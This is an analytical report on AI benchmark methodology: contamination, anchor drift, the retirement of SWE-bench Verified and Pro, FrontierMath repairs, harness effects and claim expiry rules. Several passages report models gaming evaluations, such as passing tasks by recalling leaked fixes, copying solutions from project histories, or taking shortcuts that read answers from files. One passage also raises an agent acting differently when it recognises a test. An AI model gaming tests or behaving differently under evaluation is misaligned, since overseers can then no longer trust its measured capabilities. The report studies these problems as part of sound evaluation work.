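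Tuning for particular benchmarks can inflate the index too. Ho and colleagues compared nine recent benchmarks on which leading developers had published scores with ten on which they had not. Estimated capability was 0.12 units higher on the first group, equal to about two and a half months of progress at the rate they measured. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but with only 19 benchmarks the comparison could easily have missed a real effect. Epoch AI says there is some evidence that developers of open-weight models tune for benchmarks more aggressively.

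Epoch AI refits the index as new results arrive, so a model's value can shift even if nobody has tested it again. Anyone who cites the index in a promotion claim should record the date and take both systems' values from the same fit.

Government evaluators use a similar approach. CAISI (2026) estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier, using a scale on which a 200-point gain triples a model's odds of solving a task. A gain of that size would raise a model's chance of solving a task from 50% to 75%.

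### When an anchor drifts

Anchors are the items most exposed to leakage because evaluators keep using them after retiring the rest of a version. After five versions, a team that tests commercial models has sent each anchor to outside companies at least five times, and a new item perhaps once.

Leaked anchors distort the link in the newer system's favour. Suppose the successor had memorised the answers to eight of the 100 anchors that it would otherwise have failed, so it could solve only 71% without them. Its 64% on the new items then implies that they are 0.32 units harder than the anchors, not 0.75. The old agent would have solved about 67% of the new items, so the successor is 3 points worse on them instead of 7 points better.

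To check one anchor, the team estimates each new model's ability from the other anchors and tests whether the models do better on this one than those estimates predict. If 20 models each have a predicted 50% chance of solving the anchor, 17 or more would solve it by chance only 0.13% of the time. But a team that checks 100 anchors should expect a few odd results, and a Bonferroni correction would require at least 18 of the 20 models to solve an anchor before the team flags it. With only three models the check is useless, because all three would solve the anchor by chance one time in eight.

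School testers have the same difficulty on a larger scale. *Identifying Causes of Test Unfairness* (2026) reports that, in simulated exams with 60 anchor items, a check for one simple form of item bias detected it 47% of the time with 1,000 test-takers and 97% with 4,000.

A team with few models can check the anchors as a group instead. It sets aside a second group of March items and runs them only on the frozen panel, on its own machines. In June it runs the successor on both groups. If the successor beats its predicted score on the regular anchors but not on the reserved items, the regular anchors have probably leaked. The team should also rerun the panel on the regular anchors to check that the harness and scorer haven't changed.

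An anchor can also become easier because new models have improved at one skill, so someone should read the item and the agents' logs before deciding to drop it. That decision should follow a rule the team set in advance.

Replacing the anchors regularly limits their exposure. The March and June versions could share one set of 100 items, and the June and September versions another set drawn from June's new items, so that no item appears in more than two versions. But errors accumulate with each link. If each link has an independent margin of error of 4 points, a comparison across four links has a margin of 8 points.

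### Fading out old benchmarks

A team that combines several benchmarks may want to reduce the weight of a saturated one gradually instead of choosing a day to remove it. Hudson (2026), in *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation*, does this for 452 public benchmarks that a bank might use to shortlist models:

weight = discrimination × coverage × recency.

Discrimination here is the spread of the top ten scores among models released in the past 12 months. Coverage is the share of those models that have a score on the benchmark, and recency is higher when the newest of those models have scores. Hudson rescales each factor to run from 0 to 1. The first row of this table is Hudson's example, and the other two are hypothetical.

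| Benchmark | Discrimination | Coverage | Recency | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Niche test that still separates the leaders | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.054 |
| Saturated test that every developer reports | 0.05 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.045 |
| Popular test that still separates the leaders | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.576 |

The formula gives the saturated test a low weight, as intended, but it gives almost the same weight to a niche test that may be the most relevant one for the job. Hudson acknowledges this problem for specialised compliance tests. Leaked answers can also raise a benchmark's weight. If ten leading models would all score 80% without leakage, but five have seen enough answers to score 95%, the spread of scores increases and the benchmark looks more useful.

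Hudson compared the full formula with equal weights, discrimination alone, and discrimination times coverage. Every pair of resulting rankings had a correlation above 0.90. Correlations that high are reassuring for choosing a shortlist, but they cover all the models, and a promotion claim usually concerns two near the top. In the IT management ranking, the first and second models changed places when discrimination was the only factor.

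Fisher information provides a different way to reduce a test's weight over time, because it depends on the model as well as the test item. A test that the best models have saturated can still separate weaker ones and link today's scores to those of older models. Hudson's formula gives a benchmark the same weight for every model in a given period, so it would not preserve these uses.

Fading weights don't make scores comparable over time. Hudson's ratings come from head-to-head comparisons and are centred on the average model, so Hudson warns against comparing them across runs after large additions of data. A plain weighted average has a similar problem. If an agent scores 95% on an old test and 60% on a new one, cutting the old test's weight from 50% to 10% lowers its average from 77.5% to 63.5%, even though the agent hasn't changed. The team should recalculate the incumbent's average with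 the new weights before comparing it with a candidate's.

### Unlinked revisions in forecasts

Forecasters often draw a trend through scores from successive versions of a test. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, audited the public evidence for such trends up to 12 August 2026 and found that revising a test can change its scale. Seven systems had results on both METR's original suite and its enlarged one. If the new suite had multiplied every time horizon by the same factor, the slope between the two sets of results, on a logarithmic scale, would be 1. The slope was 1.206, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.021 to 1.390. A model with twice another's horizon on the old suite would have about 2.3 times its horizon on the new one.

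Joining old results from the first suite to new results from the second would mix this stretching with real progress. METR published estimates for both suites, so readers can compare them. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days on the first suite to 131 on the second, close to the 137 expected from Costa's slope, while the estimate for the full series barely changed. The 165-day estimate had a confidence interval of 129 to 211 days, so the difference could also be noise.

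Costa's other example is the move from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, to the harder MMLU-Pro. Across six systems, the slope was 0.976 when Costa converted the scores to log-odds, which suggests that the new test was harder by about the same amount for all six. With plain percentages it was 1.312, which suggests that the new test widened the differences between systems. Costa doesn't treat either scale as the only correct one. MMLU-Pro also changed the kind of reasoning the questions require.

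The audit is a preprint by one researcher, and its method treats the old scores as free of error. Each of its links also includes too few systems to reliably detect a slope that differs from 1 by less than about 25%. Costa estimates that detecting a 10% difference would take 23 to 31 systems tested on both versions, if their scores were as noisy and as widely spread as those in the audit. A panel chosen to cover the whole range of old scores could need fewer, so the coding team should include some weak models as well as the strongest ones it can store.

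## Repairing or retiring a benchmark

Linking lets a team compare scores across versions of a test, but the team must first decide whether the old test is worth updating. *Deprecating Benchmarks* (San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues, 2025) uses "deprecation" to mean a decision to stop evaluating current and future models with a benchmark. Partial deprecation repairs the benchmark by correcting or removing only its faulty parts, while full deprecation retires the whole benchmark.

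### Seven criteria and three steps

San Joaquin and colleagues list seven faults that can justify deprecation, and suggest a remedy for five of them.

| Fault | What goes wrong | Suggested remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Saturation | Scores near the ceiling reveal little about further gains | None given |
| Contamination | Models have memorised leaked items | Repair, by removing leaked items or varying their details |
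| Statistical bias | An uneven mix of answers rewards a shortcut | Repair, by rebalancing the items |
| Annotation errors | Labels or reference answers are wrong | Repair if the errors are minor, retire the affected part or the whole test if they are widespread |
| Task obsolescence | The task no longer matters or is effectively solved | Retire |
| Invalidated assumptions | The test's simplified task no longer resembles real use | Retire |
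| Semantic drift | Words or labels have changed their meaning | None given |

Repairing a benchmark makes sense when the task is still worth testing but some items are bad. For example, if 95% of the samples in a fault-detection test are normal, a model can score 95% by calling everything normal, and a better mix of samples fixes that. Changing the samples would not help a test that asks for one planted fact in a long document if real users need a model to find several facts and reason about them.

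San Joaquin and colleagues set no numerical thresholds, and compare their criteria to case law, where earlier decisions guide later ones. A single threshold would be hard to defend, because the same errors can invalidate one claim and barely affect another. They cite a study of MMLU that found errors in 57% of the virology questions it analysed but only 6.49% of questions overall. The virology score is too unreliable to use. The overall score can still separate a strong model from a weak one, but it can't reliably separate two models that are a point apart.

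Their process has three steps:

1. **Assessment.** Someone regularly checks the benchmark against the criteria, consults its users and designers, and decides between repair and retirement. The designers can appeal.
2. **Reporting.** A public report gives the evidence, the affected version, a timetable, any replacement, and instructions for interpreting old scores.
3. **Notification.** A notice appears wherever the designers published the benchmark, catalogues mark it as deprecated, and users whose decisions depend on it hear directly.

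*BetterBench* (2024), the study behind Stanford HAI's scores, has only three criteria for maintenance and none for retirement. San Joaquin and colleagues adopt its advice to show a benchmark's version next to its name. They also draw on earlier work on datasets to recommend that designers name a contact and plan from the outset how to archive the data and code.

A fictional sample report describes real faults in SWE-bench and recommends switching to SWE-bench Verified. Seven months later, OpenAI stopped using Verified too.

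### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench gives an agent a bug report from one of 12 Python projects and checks the agent's fix with the project's own tests. The project's developers wrote those tests for one particular fix, so a different fix that also works can fail them. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* describes an attempt to repair this, which OpenAI released in 2024 with the team behind SWE-bench. Three experts reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and Verified contains 500 of them.

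The best score on Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months to February 2026. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes OpenAI's investigation of the remaining failures. At least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 problems that OpenAI's model o3 did not consistently solve over 64 runs. They found serious faults in 82 of these problems (59.4%). In 49 of the 82, the tests required details that the problem description didn't call for, such as a particular function name. In another 26, the tests checked for extra features. For example, one description covered a single bug, but its tests covered three. The last seven had other faults.

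The 82 problems are 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* reported the result as 59.4% of the benchmark's tasks, but that is their share of the audited sample. A test that rejects correct fixes makes failure more likely, so a sample of frequently failed problems will contain an unusually large share of such tests. OpenAI didn't audit the 362 problems outside the sample, which o3 solved consistently. Few of those can have tests that reject most correct fixes, although o3 may have passed some from memory.

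The sample was also badly suited to finding overly lenient tests, because problems with lenient tests are easy to pass. METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports that the projects' maintainers would reject roughly half of the agent-written fixes that pass the tests. The agents dated from mid-2024 to mid- or late 2025 and could not respond to comments. The result suggests that a pass often overstates how useful the fix would be. It doesn't mean that half the passes were wrong, because maintainers may also reject working code for its style.

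If all 82 faulty problems were impossible, the highest attainable score would be 83.6%, and the leading models had almost reached it. But a model can pass an unfair test if it has memorized what the test requires. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its reasoning on one of them, it recalled a parameter from a later version of Django that the tests required but the problem description didn't mention. Those 31 problems are worth 6.2 percentage points, slightly more than the leading models' gain over the previous six months.

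OpenAI also looked for leaks by having GPT-5, which had the answers, question three other models for up to 15 turns about each problem. All three (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash) reproduced parts of some fixes or descriptions. OpenAI says that models which had seen a problem were more likely to solve it, but it gives no figures for this or for how many problems were affected. The probes show that some problems leaked, but they don't establish OpenAI's broader conclusion that gains on Verified increasingly reflect exposure to the test.

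Ofir Press, a co-author of SWE-bench, rejects the general argument that tests built from public code are invalid. Press (2026) argues that models haven't memorised the answers, because scores on these tests start near 0%. This is a good reply to the claim that the tests were worthless from the start. It is weaker against OpenAI's finding, which Press doesn't mention, because later models may have trained on fixes and discussions that weren't in earlier models' training data.

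Epoch AI runs only the 484 problems in the test that it has validated on its own systems, according to its *SWE-bench Verified*.

### The replacement fails its own audit

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement. Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and evaluations, had built this harder test, which has 731 public tasks in several programming languages. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, also moved its public dashboard to Pro, as its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* explains. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation in July 2026, less than five months after making it.

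OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the public tasks are broken. An automated filter first flagged 286 of the 731 tasks. AI agents investigated those, and a researcher reviewed their findings and judged 200 tasks broken, or 27.4%. In a parallel review with five engineers per task, the count was 249, or 34.1%. Unlike the 59.4%, these are percentages of the whole public set, but they exclude any broken tasks the filter missed.

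*SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, a post on LessWrong, describes a separate audit of the whole set that found 15% to 24% of tasks unsolvable. This is compatible with OpenAI's estimate, because OpenAI also counted tasks that can be passed too easily. According to the post, the benchmark's maintainers did not reply to a report of the problem.

If, as OpenAI reports, 27% to 34% of the tasks are broken, only 66% to 73% are sound. The best model passed 80.3%, so at least 8 to 14 points of its score must have come from broken tasks. Lenient tests explain some of this, but the agents named them as the main fault in only 4.1% of the benchmark's tasks and the engineers in 9.4%. The model probably also passed tasks whose tests require details missing from the description, by guessing well or by remembering or finding the original fix. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular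 AI coding test is broken*, the evaluation company Artificial Analysis had already dropped Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

Pro shares a weakness with Verified because its tasks and tests also come from the histories of software projects. OpenAI now wants experienced developers to write tasks specifically for testing models. The coding team plans to build items from its own past fixes, so it runs the same risk on a smaller scale, which is why the alternative-fix check in its register matters.

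### The FrontierMath correction

Epoch AI repaired a benchmark with an even larger share of faulty items. FrontierMath is a set of very hard, mostly private mathematics problems, and Tier 4 is its hardest part. On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI reported in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After a human review, it released a corrected version on 12 June. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, together 42% of the original 350. In Tier 4, Epoch AI corrected 12 of the 50 problems and removed seven.

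Most of the faults behind FrontierMath's 42% error rate were fixable, although a rate that high might seem to call for retirement under the criteria of San Joaquin and colleagues. Each FrontierMath problem asks for a definite answer, which an expert can work out and check. A coding problem can have many correct solutions, and its tests must accept all of them and reject everything else. Coding tests are therefore harder to repair, even when a smaller share of them is faulty.

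Epoch AI kept the old version online and ran a selection of notable models on the new one. According to its announcement, reproduced in Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, scores rose while rankings stayed broadly similar. Most claims that one model was better than another at this kind of mathematics therefore still held, but claims that models could solve only a certain share of the problems did not, because the faulty problems had made the models look weaker. The same error in a test of dangerous capabilities would make models look less dangerous than they are.

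Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* describes an earlier, smaller repair that corrected old scores without rerunning everything. In January 2026, Epoch AI found faults in two Tier 4 problems. In one, only the grader was wrong, so Epoch AI regraded the models' saved answers. In the other, the problem statement was wrong, which made the saved answers useless, so Epoch AI reran the problem on every model that had scored above 10% on the tier and adjusted the scores. A team can do this only if it keeps each system's answers and can still run the systems.

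Correcting Tier 4 gave it only about three more months of use at the frontier. Two days after the corrected version's release, Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026) listed Claude Fable 5 at 88%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, or 40 of the 41 private problems, and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved. Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The repair was still worthwhile, because on the old version readers could have mistaken errors in the test for a limit of the models.

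OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it, so its own model's score deserves extra caution. That access can't explain Claude Fable 5's score of 88%, since Anthropic developed that model.

### What a saturated test can still show

Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Life After Benchmark Saturation* against automatically replacing a benchmark once the top accuracy scores bunch together. They studied CORE-Bench Hard, in which an agent must reproduce a research paper's results from its code and data. When agents' scores neared the maximum, the researchers used a language model to search the logs and checked suspicious runs themselves. They found errors in 15 tasks and shortcuts in 20. Some shortcuts let an agent read the answer from an existing file without running the code. Weaker agents had rarely got far enough to expose these faults.

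The repaired version, CORE-Bench v1.1, has 39 tasks, including ten new ones. It was saturated from the start, with one agent scoring 100% and several scoring 97.4%, so the shortcuts and errors in the original weren't the only reason for its high scores.

Nadgir and colleagues also built an out-of-distribution test, with a different mix of tasks from the original. Its 19 tasks come mainly from engineering and physics, with a few from economics and computer science. Two of the 12 agents tested solved all 19, and the top five were statistically indistinguishable. This is encouraging evidence of transfer, but a perfect score on so few tasks is compatible with a true success rate of about 83%. The researchers had removed five tasks after studying failures in 12 runs. If they examined failures more closely than passes at that stage, the final scores may be somewhat too high.

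Models still differed greatly in cost on the saturated v1.1. GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 at its high reasoning setting both scored 97.4%, but GPT-5.3-Codex cost about 60% less, which could be reason enough to switch.

It also exposed a problem with reliability. Nadgir and colleagues ran five agents five more times and asked them after each task how confident they were. The agents passed 93% of the time but reported an average confidence of only 32.1%. No agent's confidence separated its correct answers from its wrong ones better than chance, so a user couldn't save effort by checking only the answers the agent was unsure about. The second finding is less certain than the first, because agents that usually pass provide few failures to study.

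Harnesses with similar scores also differed on individual tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 82.1% with each of two harnesses, but the results differed on 12 of the 39 tasks. GPT-5.4 at its medium setting scored 94.9% with one harness and 51.3% with another, so the "saturated" test could still easily detect a bad harness.

Nadgir and colleagues ran a separate experiment to find out whether agents help people, which an accuracy score could not have shown. Five researchers tried to reproduce results from 20 papers, and they took 2.11 times as long without an agent. The exact figure is doubtful because the five were co-authors of the study and knew when they had an agent.

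A new, harder test could also measure cost and reliability. Keeping the old one makes the most sense when its tasks still resemble the work, because the team already understands the tasks, can compare new results with old ones, and doesn't have to pay for new items.

### Who should decide

A benchmark's designers know it best, but they have a reputation to protect, and some abandon a test when their funding ends. Model developers can afford a thorough audit, but they have reasons to keep a test that they lead and drop one that favours a rival. The Decoder raises the possibility of such a motive behind OpenAI's verdict on Verified, since calling a test contaminated casts doubt on competitors' scores. Self-interest alone doesn't easily explain OpenAI's conduct, because the company published evidence of leakage into its own model and later withdrew its own recommendation. But it competes on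 both tests, helped build one of them, and chose which problems to audit by looking at its own model's failures.

San Joaquin and colleagues propose letting outside bodies retire a benchmark, even without its designers' agreement. They suggest that the European Union's AI Office keep a list of deprecated tests for dangerous capabilities. Designers could appeal to a named contact, with a deadline for a reply, and independent experts would review the decisions. This suits tests that regulators rely on, where a developer might otherwise keep citing a flawed result. A public body may be too slow for a test that saturates within three months, so users will often have to decide for themselves.

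Anyone, including a competitor, should be able to report a fault, but someone with no system in the comparison should decide what to do about it. That person should publish the list of affected items and the ranking before and after the change. If removing the items moves up a system belonging to the person who reported the fault, a second reviewer should check the items.

The same conflict can arise within one company. Suppose the coding team's candidate alone solved 14 items and the incumbent alone solved four. The candidate's builders investigate the four that their agent failed, find that two have unfair tests, and remove them. The split is now 14 to 2, and equally good agents would produce a split at least that uneven only about 0.4% of the time. But suppose five of the 14 items that the builders didn't investigate have tests that accept an incomplete fix. Without those five, the split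 is 9 to 2, and the probability rises to about 6.5%. The builders may have judged every item they investigated honestly, but their result is misleading because they looked only at their own agent's failures. An engineer who isn't building either agent should review all 18 items without knowing which agent solved which.

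## Writing a claim with a scope and an expiry rule

People who rely on a test result usually see it as a short statement, such as "the new agent is 6 points better". The statement can stay in a company's documents long after the tasks have leaked or the agent has changed, and a reader can't tell from it what to check. The coding team should therefore write each promotion claim in enough detail for someone else to work out whether it still holds.

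### The parts of a claim

Suppose the team's next candidate, agent 6.0, beats agent 5.2 on a new block of 400 tasks. A usable record of that claim has eight parts.

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Systems and harness | Agent 6.0 and agent 5.2, both on harness 2.1, with 30 minutes per task and no web access |
| Comparison | Same 400 tasks, three attempts each, two successes needed to count as solved. Agent 6.0 alone solved 46 and agent 5.2 alone solved 22 |
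| Task population | Bugs confined to one of the company's services, fixed in January and February |
| Date | Run on 2 June |
| Uncertainty | A gain of 6 points, with a 95% interval from 2 to 10 |
| Uses of the test so far | None before this decision |
| Open defeaters | Nobody has checked whether agent 6.0 behaves differently when it recognises a test |
| What ends the claim | A change to either agent or the harness, a leak that preceded the run, a failed control, or 2 December at the latest |

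The team can copy the uses from its use log and the open defeaters from its register. It should record the 46 and the 22 as well as the gain, so that someone who later finds ten faulty tasks can remove them and recalculate the gain.

The task population is the easiest part of a claim to overstate. Chen and colleagues judged that 30% of the 90 self-improvement studies they examined presented a broader scope than they had tested. Among the 22 that a person also classified, the share was 55%. Both figures are rough, because two raters agreed on this question for only 53% of a sample of studies. The coding team has tested bugs confined to one service, so it should write "bugs confined to one service" instead of "software engineering".

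### Why the harness belongs in the claim

GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 show how much a score can depend on the harness. On one day in September 2026, ARC Prize reported that the model scored 62.7% with its Standard harness and 99.9% with its Provider Adapter harness. The Standard harness is the same for every developer's models, and a model carries forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, using features that OpenAI designed for its own models.

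The two headline scores also came from different reasoning settings, which control how much a model works through a problem before it acts. The full results show the two effects separately.

| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
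| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

At the maximum reasoning setting, changing the harness raised the score by 35.9 points. With the adapter, the reasoning setting hardly affected the score, and even the lowest score was 34 points above the best on the Standard harness.

Both scores can be correct because they measure different things. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different developers under the same conditions, and the adapter to test how well a model does with its own developer's features. A company that plans to use those features would learn more from the adapter score, as long as it compares that score with others from a similar set-up.

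According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, the comparison that spread was Astra's 99.9% against GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but only the lower score came from the Standard harness. TNW's own launch coverage had made the same mistake. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%. The improvement over Sol is still very large, but it is 37 points smaller than the one people repeated.

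The coding team can make a similar mistake if it tests agent 6.0 on a new harness and compares the result with agent 5.2's score from the old one. It should run both agents on the harness that the company will use for real work. If it can't, the claim applies only to the test harness, and the difference between that harness and the company's is an unresolved reason to doubt that the result will hold in real work.

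### Matching the claim to the evidence

"The agent improves itself" can mean several things, and each needs a different experiment to test it. Chen and colleagues distinguish five claims that researchers make about self-improving systems.

| Claim | What it means for a coding agent | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Product | The final agent is better than the original | Both agents' scores on tasks that played no part in selection, with an independent grader and equal running budgets |
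| Accumulation | The agent kept getting better from round to round | A score for each retained version on one fixed set of such tasks |
| Repeatability | Running the whole process again would also produce a gain | At least two full reruns from the same start, with independent tests of each result |
| Improver gain | A later version is better at making improvements | An earlier and a later version each improve the same starting agent on the same budget |
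| Compounding | That advantage keeps growing | The same comparison, repeated over a stated number of rounds |

The team's claim about agent 6.0 is a product claim, so it needs only the evidence in the first row. The research agent's seven accepted rewrites out of 99 wouldn't be enough, because they are weak evidence of improvement on their own. Suppose a self-improving agent tests 99 changes, none of which helps, and accepts any that scores higher than the incumbent's recorded score. Chen and colleagues show that it will accept 4.2 of them on average if the errors in the scores are independent. By the same reasoning, it would accept seven or more about 11% of the time.

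A final product can be good even if progress toward it was uneven. Chen and colleagues describe a system for reading electrocardiograms whose error rate on its own feedback data fell from 39.63% to 21.33% over three rounds. Its gains on seven outside benchmarks shrank from 13.07 points in the first round to 3.01 in the second and 0.38 in the third, when three of the benchmarks got worse. Someone who saw only the feedback data would have expected much more from a fourth round than the outside results suggest.

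Claims that one improver is better than another are the hardest to test, because the improver and the agent it works on usually change together. Suppose any improver adds 10 points to agent A and 80 points to agent B. An early improver that worked on A would look far worse than a later one that worked on B, even though they were equally good. For a fair comparison, both must start from the same agent. One study did this and found that its updated improver added 7.2 points, compared with 4.9 for the original. Another ran two improvers three times each from the same start, got final scores of 0.780 and 0.782, and reported the result as inconclusive.

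Chen and colleagues also counted how often the 90 studies reported the necessary evidence. They found the studies by searching for papers that use the term "recursive self-improvement", up to 17 October 2026.

| Evidence reported | Share of studies |
|---|---|
| Results on tasks that the researchers hadn't used for any selection | 54 of 90 (60%) |
| Independent tests of two or more full reruns | 20 of 90 (22%) |
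| A promotion rule that allows for noise in the scores | 17 of 90 (19%) |
| Tests across rounds, among studies that claim accumulating gains | 27 of 45 (60%) |
| A matched comparison from the same start, among studies that claim a better improver | 4 of 26 (15%) |

Some of these figures are more reliable than others. A language-model assistant proposed the first set of codes, and a person independently coded a random sample of 30 papers. A third reader settled their 177 disagreements and chose the human coding in 174. The figure for reruns is fairly reliable, because the two codings agreed on 97% of the sample. The 60% for unused tasks is probably too high, because the share was 45% in the human-coded sample of these studies.

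The 19% figure for noise-aware promotion rules needs the most caution. The two codings agreed on 80% of papers, but Cohen's kappa was only 0.14, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Most papers have no such rule, so two coders who usually answer "no" will often agree by chance. The category is also broad, covering both rules that simply repeat a noisy test and methods such as REUSE that limit errors across a whole search.

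The census records only what papers report, so it may miss checks that researchers ran but didn't describe. A team that wants to adopt a self-improving system should ask its developers for the missing evidence before assuming none exists. If the developers ran the loop only once, the team can still accept a claim about the agent it produced, but shouldn't expect another run to produce an equally good agent.

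### Validity windows and reliability ceilings

Gilda and Gilda (2026), in *Position*, argue that evaluation scores are perishable claims and should be labeled with the scope of the test, the strength of the evidence, and a date after which someone should repeat the evaluation. They divide evidence into four tiers, each with a limit on reliability that a larger sample can't raise.

| Tier | Type of evidence | Ceiling |
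|---|---|---|
| F0 | A language model as judge, or crowd workers | 0.70 |
| F1 | A structured marking scheme or an automatic metric | 0.85 |
| F2 | A controlled human evaluation or a randomised comparison of two versions | 0.95 |
| F3 | A mathematical proof | 1.00 |

They suggest that crowd workers' ratings might remain valid for weeks, a controlled study for months, and a proof indefinitely. Once a result's validity period ends, its reliability drops to a floor that means "uncertain, not disproved". A lapsed promotion claim should likewise be treated as unsupported but not false.

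The ceilings have little support. Gilda and Gilda base the 0.70 partly on a finding that language models' assessments of themselves are only 25% to 39% faithful. *Lie to Me* (2026) explains that those figures come from an experiment that inserted hints into multiple-choice questions and examined whether the models' written reasoning reflected what had influenced them. The experiment didn't measure how often a language model judges another system's answer correctly, and Gilda and Gilda give no calculation that leads from those figures to 0.70. They also cite a bias towards polished answers among language models that act as judges, which is a reason for caution but doesn't yield that number either.

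The 0.95 for human evaluation is just as hard to justify. Gilda and Gilda themselves cite research in which most human evaluations of generated text failed to reproduce. A careful automatic test can also be better than a careless human one. If the coding team's scorer has passed all its controls, a ceiling of 0.85 based only on its type adds nothing to what the team already knows.

Applying the ceilings directly to scores also confuses a model's accuracy with the evaluator's confidence in the measurement. Gilda and Gilda point out that the best models score 0.97 on one science test and 0.96 on a mathematics test, both above the F1 ceiling. A score of 0.97 means that a model answered 97% of the questions correctly. Capping both a 0.97 and a 0.90 at 0.85 would hide a difference that the test may have measured well.

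Gilda and Gilda say that static tests last 6 to 12 months before leakage makes their scores meaningless, and they credit this to *LiveBench* (White, Dooley and colleagues, 2024). The main text of *LiveBench* contains no such measurement. It gives six months only as the time its monthly updates take to renew the whole test, and White, Dooley and colleagues choose which tasks to replace by how easy they have become as well as by how old they are. Gilda and Gilda don't measure how fast evidence decays either, and they leave that to future work.

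LiveBench's early updates also show little sign of rapid decay. Model rankings before and after each of the first two updates had a correlation above 0.997. This evidence is limited because the first update mostly added questions and the second replaced only 132 of 1,000, so the rankings were unlikely to change much. A team can reasonably set a review date six months out, but LiveBench isn't evidence that a test remains sound for that long or fails soon afterwards.

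### The weakest-link rule

Gilda and Gilda also want to change how evaluators combine results. In their example, a model scores 0.92 for reasoning, 0.41 for factual accuracy, 0.95 for fluency and 0.88 for coherence. The average, 0.79, hides the poor factual accuracy, so their weakest-link rule uses the lowest score, 0.41, instead. This rule is one end of a pessimism setting, where 1 gives the lowest score, 0.5 the average and 0 the highest. They recommend the lowest score for safety-critical uses and ask evaluators to always state their setting.

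Ranking models by their lowest score instead of their average can change which ones come out on top. On HELM Lite, a public leaderboard from Stanford with 54 models and ten tests, the top five by average score and the top five by lowest score have no model in common. The ranking by lowest score isn't necessarily better, because the lowest scores tend to come from tests on which every model scores low, such as a translation test with a score of 0.26. That test uses BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation, so 0.26 isn't comparable to answering 26% of questions correctly. Evaluators should put scores on comparable scales before they look for the lowest, for example by measuring each against the minimum that the job requires.

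The weakest-link rule, which rates a claim by its lowest value, makes most sense when every part of the claim must hold. A coding agent that fixes bugs well but leaks customers' data isn't fit for use, and an average would hide that. But the rule can overstate confidence, because the chance that all the conditions hold is at most the probability of the least likely one. Suppose a claim depends on five conditions, such as a sound scorer and unleaked tasks, and the team is 90% sure of each. The rule gives 90%, but the chance that all five hold is only 59% if they are independent.

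The rule can also be too strict when two results support the same conclusion. If agent 6.0 does better in both a controlled human study and a language-model judge's evaluation, capping their combined reliability at the judge's 0.70 would make the evidence look weaker than the human study alone. Gilda and Gilda partly allow for this by applying the rule only to qualities that depend on one another and recommending a probabilistic combination for independent ones.

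One of the three objections they anticipate is that the rule is too conservative, because a model could excel at nine things out of ten and receive the score for the tenth. They reply that evaluators can choose a less pessimistic setting as long as they disclose it. That is fair, but it doesn't give evaluators a method for choosing the setting.

A rerun should renew a claim only if it fixes whatever made the old result expire. After a leak, that means using new tasks. This rule addresses another objection, that teams could rerun an old test just to get a new date. Gilda and Gilda reply that refreshing weak evidence can't raise it above its tier's ceiling, but a rerun on leaked tasks would still give the same inflated score and start a new validity window.

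They also consider the objection that fixed tiers could become bureaucratic and discourage better methods. They answer that the tiers are defaults for the research community to calibrate, conceding that the present numbers are provisional. The coding team can use the labels for scope and expiry now and leave out the ceilings.

### Expiry by date and by event

The team should set both an event-based rule and a fixed date, so that the claim lapses at the first listed event, or on the date if none occurs. An event-based rule responds to the actual fault, but only if someone is watching for it. A date is easy to check and protects the team from changes that nobody notices, but it can end a sound claim too early or leave a bad one in place for months after a leak.

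The events don't all make the same claims lapse. A leak after a test run, for example, can't have raised that run's scores.

| Event | What lapses | What can still stand |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks leaked before or during the run | Claims that depend on those tasks | Results on other tasks |
| Tasks leaked after the run | The test's use for later candidates | The recorded comparison, for unchanged agents |
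| The use budget ran out | The test's use for approving later candidates | Promotions made within the budget |
| The leading agents saturated the test | Its use for showing that one of them is better | Earlier results, and claims that a new agent is not much worse |
| Someone changed an agent or the harness | Claims about the changed version | Claims about the old version, if it is still in use |
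| A control failed | Every result that the fault could have affected | Results from before the fault appeared |

A failed control can affect many claims at once. Gilda and Gilda built a harness in which one program misread another's results and recorded every script failure as a success. They found the fault only by examining the database, because their ordinary software tests had missed it. A control script designed to fail would have exposed it. A team that finds such a fault needs the harness version in each claim to know which results to withdraw.

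The rule for changes has to allow for trivial ones. Gilda and Gilda revised their harness's output format 13 times in five weeks. If every revision had ended all earlier claims, a claim would have lasted less than three days on average. After a change that affects only the scoring or the format, the coding team could rescore its saved outputs and keep the claim if no result changes. It has to run the agent again if a model, a prompt or a tool changes.

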